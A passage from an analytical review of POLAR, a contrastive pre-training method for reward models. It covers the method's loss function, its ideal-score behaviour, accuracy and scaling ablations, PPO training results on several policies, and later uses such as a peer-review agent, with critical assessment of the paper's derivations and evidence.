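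The RMB scores also need careful interpretation because GPT-4 produced the labels. The 40M version agrees with GPT-4 89.3% of the time, more often than Zhou and colleagues' human annotators did, so it has probably learned some of the preferences of language models, which labelled much of its training data. Leaked test items could also explain the score, but Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a test prompt, and a stricter search found no further contamination.

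More recent comparisons still rank these models first among reward models that output a single number. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) lists the 40M version first, with 96.0%, on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) gave the standard Llama version the highest average of the single-number models it listed. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with checkable answers, that version scored 80.0%, slightly below RationaleRM, a generative reward model (82.0%), and Auto-Rubric, which grades responses against written criteria (80.9%). The 40M version scored 83.4% in Liu and colleagues' own tests, which would put it ahead of both. Neither comparison covers every open reward model, so a better one may exist.

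### What contrastive pre-training has to beat

An experiment that compares contrastive pre-training only with the same backbone and no extra stage omits a strong alternative, pre-training on forum votes, which also improves on that baseline and needs no paid annotators. A fairer control would train the same backbone on an equal number of tokens of forum pairs, then fine-tune both models on the same preference labels. The comparison should use both a small and a large set of labels, because WorldPM's advantage nearly disappeared in the largest model once 800,000 pairs were available. The POLAR experiments compare against WorldPM, and the experiments with web text compare against Skywork models, so both go beyond the baseline with no extra stage.

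A comparison at equal cost must also count the cost of producing the labels. Skywork's data needed human verification and many judgments by language models, which a contrastive method avoids. That money could instead buy a few thousand careful labels to add after a contrastive stage, and the WorldPM results suggest that even 7,000 labels can help considerably after the right pre-training.

The best argument for training without labels is that ordinary text is far more plentiful than labelled comparisons. Wang and colleagues could collect only 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, because most questions there have only one answer and many answers have no votes. Liu and colleagues found more pairs, but adding them without sorting gave almost no improvement. A contrastive method can turn nearly any text into training pairs, but this helps only if reward models keep improving as the number of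 such pairs grows, including on the tests of taste where more forum votes made no difference.

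## Learning to recognise which model wrote a response

POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning, is a contrastive method that treats two responses to the same prompt as a match if the same language model, or policy, wrote both, and as a mismatch otherwise. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters to distinguish matches from mismatches, then fine-tuned them on human rankings.

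They avoid judgments of quality at this stage because no single standard suits every use. For any criterion that ranks a set of responses, another may rank them in reverse, and nobody can list all the criteria in advance. Askell and colleagues had suspected a version of this problem, in which models had to unlearn one forum's ranking before they could learn another. Authorship labels involve no such ranking, and anyone with a collection of language models can produce more of them by generating more text.

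### The data and the loss

Each training example starts with a prompt, usually the opening of a document from an ordinary pre-training corpus, cut at a random length between 1 and 1,024 tokens. Two different policies are then drawn at random from a pool. The first continues the prompt twice, producing a reference response and a positive, and the second continues it once, producing the negative. Because all three responses continue the same prompt, the reward model cannot do well just by checking relevance.

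The reward model reads the prompt, the reference and one candidate as a single sequence and scores the candidate. Write r(x, a₁, y) for the score of candidate y to prompt x when the reference is a₁. With a₂ for the positive and b for the negative, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with one change, which is that both scores now depend on a reference as well as a prompt.

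The pool of 184 policies includes 53 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 53 chat models, which have also learned to follow instructions. The other 78 are checkpoints of one base model, InternLM3-8B, saved at different points in its training. The published models range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters and come from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi.

Base models and checkpoints wrote 3.56 trillion of the 3.6 trillion tokens, and chat models wrote the remaining 1%. The contrastive stage therefore contains very few assistant responses to requests, which are what a reward model usually has to score. If every policy was equally likely to be drawn, about 35% of the comparisons between base models involved two checkpoints of InternLM3-8B. These checkpoints differ mainly in how long the model had trained, which is closer to a difference in quality than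 most differences between models are.

The sampling settings affect how easy the policies are to tell apart. Dou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. At each step, they limited the policy to its 50 most likely tokens, and then to the most likely of these that together covered 90% of the probability. Lower temperatures gave too little contrast between policies, while higher ones distorted each policy's characteristic behaviour. Some policies kept repeating themselves. The team shortened the repeated passages but left some repetition in, because it helps to identify the policy. A reward model can use any such clue, including gaps in a policy's knowledge or phrases it uses often.

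Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model took 912 Nvidia H800 GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. The smaller model was trained on 0.94 trillion tokens, which took about 18,000 GPU-hours. Neither figure includes generating the text, which Dou and colleagues expect to take much more compute than preparing ordinary training data. Both models started from InternLM2.5 backbones. The larger backbone had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, so the contrastive stage almost doubled its training text.

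### What the ideal score measures

A small example shows what a model learns from this loss. Suppose the pool has only two policies and a prompt has only two possible answers. Policy 1 answers "yes" 90% of the time and policy 2 answers "yes" 20% of the time. One policy, chosen with equal probability, writes both the reference and the positive, and the other writes the negative.

If the reference is "yes", policy 1 wrote it with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. The positive is then "yes" and the negative "no" with probability

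0.82 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.593.

The opposite case, where the positive answer is "no" and the negative answer is "yes", has probability 0.147. In the remaining 26% of cases the two answers are the same, so they provide no training signal. The loss is lowest when the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by the logarithm of the odds, log(0.593/0.147) ≈ 1.39.

If the reference is "no", policy 2 wrote it with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The probability that the positive is "no" and the negative is "yes" is now 0.642, the probability of the reverse is 0.098, and the ideal score is 1.88 higher for "no". This gap is larger than the one after a reference of "yes" because "no" is better evidence of which policy wrote the reference. The reward model has learned to prefer the answer that matches the reference, whether or not that answer is right. If the right answer is "yes",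 a reference of "no" makes the ideal reward model favour the wrong one.

Longer references would usually make the gap larger, because they contain more evidence about which policy wrote them. If it were certain that policy 1 wrote the reference, the odds in favour of "yes" would be (0.9 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.2), or 36 to 1, and the gap would be 3.58. If both policies were equally likely to have written the reference, the gap would be zero.

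Recognising a source is also different from measuring how similar two texts are. Suppose policy 1 answers "yes" 60% of the time, "certainly" 30% and "no" 10%, while policy 2 answers "yes" 19%, "certainly" 1% and "no" 80%. When the reference is "yes" and the other two responses are "yes" and "certainly", the positive is "certainly" 71% of the time, because policy 2 hardly ever uses that word. The reward model should therefore score "certainly" above "yes", even though "yes" is an exact copy of the reference.

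With many policies, the density-ratio result gives the ideal score approximately as

r(x, a₁, y) ≈ log Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c,

where wᵢ is the probability that policy i wrote the reference, q is the average of all the policies in the pool, and c is a constant for that prompt and reference. A response scores highly if the likely authors of the reference would write it much more often than the average policy would. If the reference comes from a strong model, such responses will often be good ones. But in the training data a weak model is as likely as a strong one to provide the reference, so the contrastive stage alone gives the reward model no reason to prefer strong models. The NeurIPS slides for the work, *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), accordingly describe the score as a relative distance between the candidate and reference policies, and not as a measure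 of absolute good or bad.

### Does the KL penalty lead to this loss?

Dou and colleagues present their loss as a consequence of how reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works. They start from the earlier formula for the optimal policy π*, which is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This step is correct. Any reward is, apart from a constant for each prompt, a logarithmic density ratio between the policy it would ideally produce and the starting policy.

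They then average this reward over responses drawn from π*, which gives β times the KL divergence of π* from π₀, ignoring the constant. From this they conclude that a reward model can work by measuring how far the policy being trained is from a target policy. I don't think that follows. The average compares two fixed policies and is larger the further apart they are, whereas the reward in POLAR has to increase as the policy being trained gets closer to its target.

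This affects only the claim that the loss follows from the KL-penalised objective, not the loss itself. The next formula in the derivation has the same problem, since it sets the divergence equal to the average reward, while the accompanying text assigns larger rewards to smaller differences. The score also changes during the derivation, from a function of one response measured against π₀ to a comparison of two responses that does not include π₀.

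The density-ratio result offers a better justification. If it is clear from the reference that the target policy π* wrote it, the ideal score becomes log π*(y|x) − log q(y|x), plus a constant. This is the reward in the formula above with β = 1 and the pool average q in place of the starting policy. The match is good if the policy being trained resembles the pool average and the pool contains something like the target, but neither is guaranteed. For example, GPT-4o wrote some of the references the team used later but was not in the pool.

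Even a reward that exactly matches the density ratio between the target and the starting policy does not guarantee that the trained policy will imitate the target exactly. In the two-answer example, suppose policy 2 is the starting policy, policy 1 is the target, and the reward is the density ratio between them. At β = 1 the optimal policy answers "yes" 90% of the time, as the target does, but at β = 0.5 it answers "yes" 99.7% of the time. A weaker penalty thus moves the policy past the target, towards whatever most distinguishes the target from the starting policy.

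### Fine-tuning on human rankings

The second stage uses human judgments on 150,000 prompts with three ranked responses each. The best response serves as the reference, the second-best as the positive and the worst as the negative, and the loss has the same form as before. The reward model therefore learns which of two responses people ranked higher, given a third that they ranked above both. This stage took about half an hour on 16 GPUs.

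Most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, two public datasets with two responses per prompt. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 wrote a third response, and company staff with relevant expertise ranked all three. These details come from the paper's appendix, but in the main text Dou and colleagues write that a single policy produced all three responses. The difference matters because a response from one of these strong models would probably often rank first and become the reference. Fine-tuning could then partly teach the reward model to favour responses that resemble those four models' output.

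Two published examples show how much the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's scores still depend on the reference. In both, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the responses scored are almost the same. Dou and colleagues used a one-sentence reference, while the reference in the example from InternLM's *POLAR*, the code repository for the models, also spells out the word letter by letter.

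| Response | Score with the short reference | Score with the spelled-out reference |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, answer 3 | 0.69 | −6.71 |
| Letters spelled out, answer 3 | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| One sentence, answer 2 | −9.52 | −10.82 |

The two correct responses swap ranks when the reference changes, and the wrong one stays last. With the spelled-out reference, the correct response that spells out the letters scores 4.7 higher than the correct one-sentence response, a larger gap than the 4.1 between the correct one-sentence response and the wrong one.

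However, fine-tuned POLAR models do more than compare wording. In another example, the prompt asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A near copy of the reference that replaces the giant sandworms with dark wizards scores −7.7, while an accurate joke in completely different words scores higher, at −6.9. The team chose these examples, so they show what the model can do but not how often it does it.

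### Accuracy with the best response in view

For the main accuracy test, Dou and colleagues took 3,162 prompts from RMB, gave the reward model the top-ranked response as a reference, and tested whether it scored the second-ranked response above the third. They added prompts from real users, with responses ranked by human annotators. Guessing would still score 50%, but the reward model is given a response that the judge (GPT-4 for RMB) ranked above both candidates. The results therefore cannot be compared with ordinary RMB scores, such as those of the Skywork-V2 models.

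The five baselines were two InternLM2 reward models, two first-generation Skywork models and the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. On STEM questions, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model reached 81.0%, compared with 54.8% for the baseline the team reports as best. On creative writing it reached 85.5%, compared with 57.9%. On average, it scored 5.8 points higher than WorldPM, which has about ten times as many parameters, and 3.9 points higher than the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model (76.3% compared with 72.4%).

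The STEM and creative-writing figures rest on few items. The reported percentages are consistent with 84 STEM items and 76 creative-writing items. If those totals are right, POLAR ranked 68 STEM items correctly and the baseline ranked 46. That difference of 22 items is too large to be luck, but a difference of three or four percentage points in either category is only about three items. The reasoning category seems to have had just 13 items.

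Some of POLAR's lead might come simply from seeing the best response. To check this, Dou and colleagues also included that response in the baselines' prompts as the desired output. Average accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.5% for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model and from 72.4% to 70.6% for the larger Skywork model. On STEM, however, the InternLM2 model improved from 52.4% to 60.7%, which is higher than the 54.8% reported for the best baseline. Using the 60.7% result reduces POLAR's STEM lead from 26.2 points to 20.3. The team reports each baseline's results either with or without the reference, whichever was better, but apparently chose by overall accuracy and not separately for each category.

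This check cannot show how much the reference helps, because the baselines had not been trained to use one. A simpler and more informative comparison uses an OpenAI embedding model, which turns texts into vectors and can score each candidate by its similarity to the reference without any training on preferences. It scored far above the conventional reward models on the two categories in POLAR's headline result, reaching 72.9% on STEM and 78.1% on creative writing. However, it averaged only 65.5% across all categories and did no better than chance on coding.

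### How much of the gain comes from pre-training

Dou and colleagues trained two further reward models at each size to separate the effects of the contrastive stage and the references. One was fine-tuned with references on the same human rankings, but without the contrastive stage. The other was a conventional reward model, with neither. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Size | Training | STEM | Creative writing | Average |
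|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | Conventional | 59.5 | 57.9 | 63.3 |
| 1.8 billion | References only | 75.0 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| 1.8 billion | References and pre-training | 79.8 | 85.5 | 74.0 |
| 7 billion | Conventional | 54.8 | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| 7 billion | References only | 77.4 | 86.8 | 76.5 |
| 7 billion | References and pre-training | 81.0 | 85.5 | 76.3 |

At 7 billion parameters, the model without pre-training was slightly more accurate on average. On STEM, POLAR beat the reported baseline by 26.2 points, and the model without pre-training beat it by 22.6. The 3.6-point difference is about three items. On creative writing, the model without pre-training scored one item higher than the pre-trained model. Contrastive pre-training can therefore explain at most a small part of the STEM gain and none of the creative-writing gain.

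The smaller model did improve, by 1.4 points on average, but the pre-trained version had seen almost a trillion more tokens than the version it was compared with. A control that used the same amount of compute to train on forum votes, or just to predict more text, could show whether the improvement came from learning to recognise which model wrote a response.

Averages can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Pre-training raised accuracy on chat prompts from 71.8% to 79.1% in the larger model and from 70.6% to 75.1% in the smaller one, but the larger model's accuracy on brainstorming prompts fell from 79.9% to 72.3%. The chat gain is the best sign in these results that the contrastive stage teaches something about preferences, because it appears at both sizes and in a fairly large category.

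References made a much larger difference, raising average accuracy by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger one. Part of this gain may come from extra information during training. The conventional model learned from the same preference pairs but never saw the best response. Each ranking could have provided two more pairs that included it, so a conventional model trained on all three pairs would have been a stronger control.

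The team also tested the smaller model after pre-training alone, before it had seen any human rankings. Its average accuracy was 66.3%, which Dou and colleagues do not consider meaningful performance. That seems too harsh, since 66.3% is well above chance. It is also almost equal to the 66.7% of the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, whose developers used over 2.4 million preference pairs. The contrastive stage evidently lets a reward model make some use of a good reference. However, fine-tuning with references teaches the same skill from 150,000 rankings, and little of the benefit of pre-training remains afterwards.

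Pre-training might matter more when there are fewer labels. WorldPM's forum stage helped most when only 7,000 preference pairs were available, but POLAR's ablations all used the full 150,000 rankings, so they don't test this. Dou and colleagues argue that POLAR needs far fewer labels than its rivals, and they support this by listing about 40 million labelled samples for Skywork-Reward-8B. Elsewhere in the appendix, they describe the same model as trained on 80,000 pairs. The larger number matches the collection behind Skywork-V2, which was not among the baselines. POLAR used almost twice as many labelled examples as Skywork-Reward-8B, and each example required people to rank three responses. POLAR did use far fewer labels than WorldPM, which had 15 million pairs, but nearly all of WorldPM's labels were forum votes that cost nothing to collect.

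Dou and colleagues defend the contrastive stage by citing their reinforcement learning experiments, in which reward models with pre-training produced better policies than reward models without it.

### Scaling

To test whether contrastive pre-training keeps improving with scale, Dou and colleagues trained five reward models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. They measured the contrastive loss on held-out examples and fitted it as a function of the number of parameters N:

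loss = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425).

The fit is close, with an R² of 0.989 (a perfect fit would give 1). Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.0425), or 0.971, a reduction of about 3%. A second fit gives the loss as 2.4 · C^(−0.0342), where C is the computing power used in training, so doubling C reduces the loss by about 2.3%.

Guessing would give a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The first formula gives 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion. At these losses, the geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct candidate, the one with the same author as the reference, is 65% and 69% respectively. A model twenty times as large is therefore only modestly better at the task, although the improvement is regular.

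The formulas predict how well a model tells policies apart. There is no similar fit for preference accuracy, and the results from the two full-sized models give little reason to expect one. Average accuracy rose from 74.0% at 1.8 billion parameters to 76.3% at 7 billion with pre-training, and from 72.6% to 76.5% without it. If recognising which policy wrote a response helped a model predict preferences, the advantage of pre-training should have grown with the larger model and its 3.6 trillion tokens, but it disappeared. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are well above the range used to fit the formulas.

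### Use by other groups

The team released both sizes with and without fine-tuning, so other researchers can repeat the accuracy tests or fine-tune the pre-trained versions on their own rankings. Few seem to have done so. In June 2026 the Hugging Face page for *POLAR-7B* listed 41 downloads in the previous month and four fine-tuned versions. As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test of POLAR's preference accuracy, and no larger successor has come out.

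POLAR's need for references may be one obstacle. A conventional reward model can score a response to any prompt, but POLAR first needs a good response to compare it with. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this added burden and report early signs that a reference for a different prompt with similar reasoning can also work, but they give no figures.

References are easier to find for tasks that people have already done many times. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to write peer reviews and authors' replies, using real reviews and replies from machine-learning conferences as references. The reward combines closeness in meaning to the expert's text with checks on structure and citations. The project shares two authors with POLAR, Qipeng Guo and Kai Chen, so it is not an independent test of the idea. One limit of rewarding similarity is that two competent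 reviewers can raise different objections to the same manuscript, so an agent that finds a real flaw the reference missed gets no credit for it from the similarity part of the reward.

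## Reinforcement learning with the POLAR reward models

Contrastive pre-training hardly changed POLAR's average preference accuracy, so the case for it depends on whether policies trained against POLAR perform better. Dou and colleagues tested this with four policies that could already follow instructions: InternLM3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each policy with PPO against both sizes of POLAR and against five conventional reward models, then compared the resulting policies on 20 benchmarks.

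The training set had 1.25 million prompts, mostly from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, and none had appeared in POLAR's fine-tuning. For each prompt, a model chosen at random from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference response, and POLAR compared the policy's responses with it. One run took about two days on 32 GPUs, or three days on 64 GPUs for the largest policy.

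Conventional reward models do not need references. Dou and colleagues tried adding references to these models' prompts, but this consistently produced worse policies, so the reported results for these models come from runs without references. The table gives each policy's average benchmark score before training and after training against three of the reward models.

| Policy | Before training | WorldPM (72 billion) | POLAR (1.8 billion) | POLAR (7 billion) |
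|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

WorldPM was the best of the five conventional reward models for every policy. The smaller POLAR model has one fortieth of WorldPM's parameters but still beat it each time, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. The larger POLAR model beat it by 2.1 to 6.7 points.

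### What the averages contain

The average gives 20 very different tests equal weight. A language model does some or all of the judging in seven of them, and three of those (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench) account for 47% to 62% of the total gain from the larger POLAR model, depending on the policy. Strong language models also wrote the references, so a policy that picks up their style could gain more on these tests than the improvement in its responses warrants.

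The other 13 benchmarks test coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and have answers that a program can check. The average gains on these benchmarks are smaller but still clear. InternLM3 rose from 68.0 to 71.6, Llama from 57.1 to 61.8, the smaller Qwen from 64.2 to 68.2 and the larger Qwen from 75.7 to 78.3. The larger POLAR model leads WorldPM by 2.3 to 3.4 points on these tests, so a preference for one style among the judges can't explain all of its overall lead.

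Some of this lead comes from avoiding damage. On MMMLU-Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge, the smaller Qwen started at 53.0. The five conventional reward models brought it down to between 39.6 and 46.2, while the larger POLAR model left it at 53.2. (The smaller POLAR model did not prevent the drop, and the policy fell to 47.1.)

Other score changes are hard to interpret as changes in ability. Llama rose from 46.9 to 67.8 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, after training on prompts that are mostly ordinary chat. It more likely started giving answers in a form the scoring program accepts, since it is unlikely to have learned that much common sense from those prompts. On MuSR, which tests reasoning over several steps, the same policy fell from 60.7 to 50.7.

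Dou and colleagues write that they averaged over several random seeds, but they don't report the number of runs or the spread of the scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of the four policies trained against the larger POLAR model correspond to exactly 138, 116, 143 and 150 solved problems. Averages over several runs would rarely all be whole numbers, so some of these scores may come from a single run. A half-point gap between two averages is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

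### How much each part contributes

POLAR and WorldPM differ in several ways, including the backbone, the training data and the use of references. To separate the effects of these differences, Dou and colleagues trained InternLM3-8B against the conventional, references-only and full POLAR reward models from their accuracy ablation. The table shows the policy's average score with each reward model and the gain from each addition, with its share of the total gain in brackets.

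| Reward model | Score at 1.8 billion | Added | Score at 7 billion | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 56.49 | | 56.49 | |
| Conventional | 57.60 | 1.11 (18%) | 59.73 | 3.24 (48%) |
| With references | 59.45 | 1.85 (30%) | 60.76 | 1.03 (15%) |
| With references and pre-training | 62.60 | 3.15 (52%) | 63.18 | 2.42 (36%) |

Contrastive pre-training provides about half of the gain with the smaller reward model and about a third with the larger one. This is the best evidence for the method, because the two reward models in each comparison share a backbone, human rankings and references. Contrastive pre-training also accounts for most of POLAR's lead over WorldPM on InternLM3. When trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model without the contrastive stage, InternLM3 scored 60.76, only slightly above the 60.49 it reached with WorldPM.

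With the larger reward model, nearly all of the benefit of pre-training appears on a few tests. Pre-training raised scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench by 8 to 12 points each, and on FoFo, which tests whether a policy follows complicated formatting rules, by 8.9. On the 13 benchmarks with checkable answers, it added 0.6 points on average, while references added 1.6. With the smaller reward model, pre-training added 1.4 points on those 13 benchmarks and references added 1.1. Contrastive pre-training of the larger model thus mostly led to responses that language-model judges rated higher, which may well be a real improvement, though of the kind easiest to mistake for a change of style.

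Pre-training the larger POLAR reward model took about as many GPU-hours as 100 PPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter policy. The smaller one took about a ninth of that, and InternLM3 performed almost as well when trained with it.

The percentages are only a rough guide. POLAR's contrastive stage requires a reference, so there is no run with pre-training but without references. Some of the gain credited to pre-training may therefore arise only when pre-training is combined with references. Dou and colleagues also ran this ablation on a single policy.

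### Similar accuracy but different policies

Nine of the reward models have both an average preference accuracy and a training result for InternLM3. WorldPM's accuracy in the table is approximate because it comes from the reported difference between its accuracy and POLAR's.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy (%) | InternLM3 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 1.8 billion | 63.3 | 57.60 |
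| InternLM2, 20 billion | 66.7 | 58.09 |
| WorldPM, 72 billion | 70.5 | 60.49 |
| Conventional, 7 billion | 70.8 | 59.73 |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 72.4 | 58.34 |
| References only, 1.8 billion | 72.6 | 59.45 |
| POLAR, 1.8 billion | 74.0 | 62.60 |
| POLAR, 7 billion | 76.3 | 63.18 |
| References only, 7 billion | 76.5 | 60.76 |

Accuracy partly predicts the training result, with a correlation of 0.78 across the nine reward models. But the most accurate one, the larger model with references only, produced a policy that scored 2.4 points lower than the policy from the POLAR model it narrowly beat on accuracy. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was also more accurate than WorldPM but gave worse training results, both for this policy and for the other three.

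The two sizes of POLAR are a second case in which differences in accuracy and in training results don't match. Their average accuracies are 2.3 points apart. Policies trained with the larger one scored only about 0.6 points higher for InternLM3 and the smaller Qwen, but 1.9 points higher for the larger Qwen and 3.6 for Llama. Most of the difference for Llama comes from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench. On AlpacaEval, the Llama policy scored 50.2 with the smaller reward model and 72.3 with the larger.

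Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that POLAR scales well, but the InternLM3 ablation supports this less strongly. In that ablation, moving from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters improved the trained policy by 2.1 points with conventional reward models, 1.3 with references only and 0.6 with full POLAR models, so the pre-trained models benefited least from size. Llama may be different, but without an ablation on Llama it is unclear whether its 3.6 points come from the longer contrastive stage or just from a larger backbone.

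Dou and colleagues suspect that two reward models with the same accuracy trained such different policies because accuracy tests don't measure everything a reward model can do. Their results by category suggest a more specific explanation, that the accuracy test had a different mix of prompts from the training run. Pre-training raised accuracy on chat prompts at both sizes. The prompts used for PPO are mostly chat, and so are the benchmarks on which pre-training helped most. An accuracy test with the same mix of prompts as the training run might have ranked these two reward models correctly. But it would not have ranked all the reward models correctly, because the conventional 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on chat prompts than the 1.8-billion-parameter one (63.8% against 65.5%) and still produced the better policy.

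The scale of the scores is another possible cause, since it affects PPO but not accuracy. The gaps between POLAR's scores can be large. In an InternLM example that asks for the capital of China, with "Beijing" as the reference, the larger model gives −0.6 to "Beijing" and −11.0 to "Shanghai". Dou and colleagues mostly used their training software's recommended PPO settings and do not report the KL penalty coefficient, β. If they did not rescale the scores, a reward model with wider gaps would have changed its policy more, and some of the differences in the table would reflect this. Repeating the runs with several values of β, or comparing policies at the same KL divergence, would settle the question.

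### Copying the reference responses

A simpler explanation for POLAR's success is that the policies learned from 1.25 million responses by much stronger models. To test this, Dou and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts and references, training three of the four policies (all but Llama) to predict each reference word by word.

| Policy | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO with POLAR (7 billion) |
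|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

Copying the references left two policies' scores unchanged and raised the third's by 1.3 points. Evidently, using the references alone in the most direct way does not produce POLAR's gains.

The two methods use a reference quite differently, as the standard formulas in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) make clear. Write y* for the reference and y for a response that the policy π wrote itself. Supervised fine-tuning moves the policy's weights in the direction

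average over references of ∇ log π(y*|x),

while reinforcement learning moves them in the direction

average over the policy's own responses of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

Here ∇ log π is the change in weights that makes a response more likely. The first method makes the policy more likely to write the reference itself, even if the policy would almost never have written it. The second only shifts probability among responses the policy already writes, towards those that POLAR scores as closest to the reference. This lets the policy learn from a stronger model with less risk to its existing abilities.

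The results on individual benchmarks fit this account. Supervised fine-tuning raised the larger Qwen's AlpacaEval score from 37.3 to 75.5, close to the 78.9 the model reached with POLAR, so imitation was enough for most of that gain. However, it lowered the smaller Qwen's WildBench score from 24.3 to 2.8 and InternLM3's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 77.6 to 68.2. But all three policies did better with supervised fine-tuning than with POLAR on HellaSwag and on DROP, which tests reading comprehension.

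Dou and colleagues conclude that the training data cannot account for the improvement. This is right in the sense that copying the stronger models was not enough, but the policies still learned from them, since every score POLAR gave depended on a stronger model's response. The supervised runs may also have been poorly tuned. The paper doesn't list their settings, and a lower learning rate might have avoided some of the damage.

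The ablation on InternLM3 is a better control for imitation. The reward model without a contrastive stage used the same references in the same PPO procedure, and its policy scored 60.76, compared with 63.18 when the stage was included. Imitating strong models through reinforcement learning can explain the score of 60.76 but not the 2.42-point difference. Another control would be PPO with a plain similarity score as the reward. OpenAI's embedding model, which did well on some categories of the accuracy test, could supply that score, but nobody seems to have trained a policy against it in this setting. It would also help to test references from a model no better than the policy, which none of the runs did.

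### Policies that POLAR had already seen

Dou and colleagues credit contrastive pre-training with making POLAR reliable on unfamiliar material, but their four policies were familiar material. During pre-training, POLAR was trained to distinguish the text of three of them, and of close relatives of the fourth, from the text of other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both Qwen policies and the base models of all three belong to the pool of models that generated the pre-training text. InternLM3-8B-Instruct does not, but checkpoints of its base model make up 42% of the pool.

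This could make its scores more useful in training. A reward model that has learned to recognize a policy's habits, such as a stock opening or a typical kind of mistake, can give lower scores to responses that show them when the reference does not. It might miss the habits of a model outside the pool. The advantage would probably shrink as PPO moves the policy away from the version in the pool, but it could matter considerably early in training. The ablation cannot rule out this advantage because it used InternLM3, whose base model supplied more of the pool than any other model.

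The gains for these four policies do not show that POLAR transfers to model families outside its pool. A clean test of transfer would remove every Llama model from the pool, repeat the contrastive stage, and train Llama-3.1-8B with the resulting reward model. No one has published such a test. At the smaller size, it would take about as many GPU-hours as 12 PPO runs, plus the compute needed to generate the text.

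In a later run, InternLM trained Qwen3-8B, which is not in the pool, using a public set of DeepSeek-R1 responses as references. The policy improved on all 18 benchmarks. As before, some of the largest gains were on tests with language-model judges, with WildBench rising from 58.4 to 72.1 and AlpacaEval from 87.2 to 95.4. MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, rose from 83.7 to 93.0. Gains in competition mathematics were small, such as from 67.5 to 68.7 on the 2025 AIME. However, 44 of the 106 published models in the pool are earlier Qwen models, so the policy's family was not new to POLAR. There is also no run with another reward model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on POLAR.

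### Later training with POLAR

The laboratory that developed POLAR has since used it in larger projects. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a scientific model trained with reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task. POLAR supplied the reward for tasks such as creative writing and chat, where no program can check the answer. Its developers evidently trusted it in a large training run, but its effect on the finished model cannot be separated from that of the many other rewards used.

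Su and colleagues give more detail about their peer-review project, which started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, another policy outside the pool. The similarity part of the reward was 2 · tanh(s/10), where s is POLAR's score, so it stayed between −2 and 2. Three other parts rewarded the right structure, a sensible number of literature searches, and citations that matched papers the agent had found.

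After training, POLAR's average score for the agent's reviews rose from −2.36 to −0.91. That alone would show only that the training worked as intended, but the reviews' score from a second model, which rates relevance and was not used in training, also rose, from 0.79 to 0.90. Human annotators compared the agent's reviews with those written by people and preferred the agent's 85% of the time, up from 80% before training. For replies to reviewers, the figure rose from 70% to 80%. All the reported percentages are multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 comparisons per system. If there were 20, the improvements amount to one comparison for reviews and two for replies, too few to distinguish from chance.

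Rewarding a policy for resembling its references can also train it toward worse outputs if it is already better than them. Annotators preferred the untrained model's reviews to the human ones in 80% of cases, yet the training rewarded the model for resembling the human ones. GPT-5.2's reviews resembled the human ones less, with a POLAR score of −2.05, and annotators preferred GPT-5.2's reviews 90% of the time. Any real improvement in the agent's reviews may be due more to the citation reward, which rose from −0.93 to about 0.79.

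The problem did not arise in the original experiments, where the references came from models much stronger than the policies. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use, so they would have to pay experts to write references or select the best of their own model's responses.

### The cost of references

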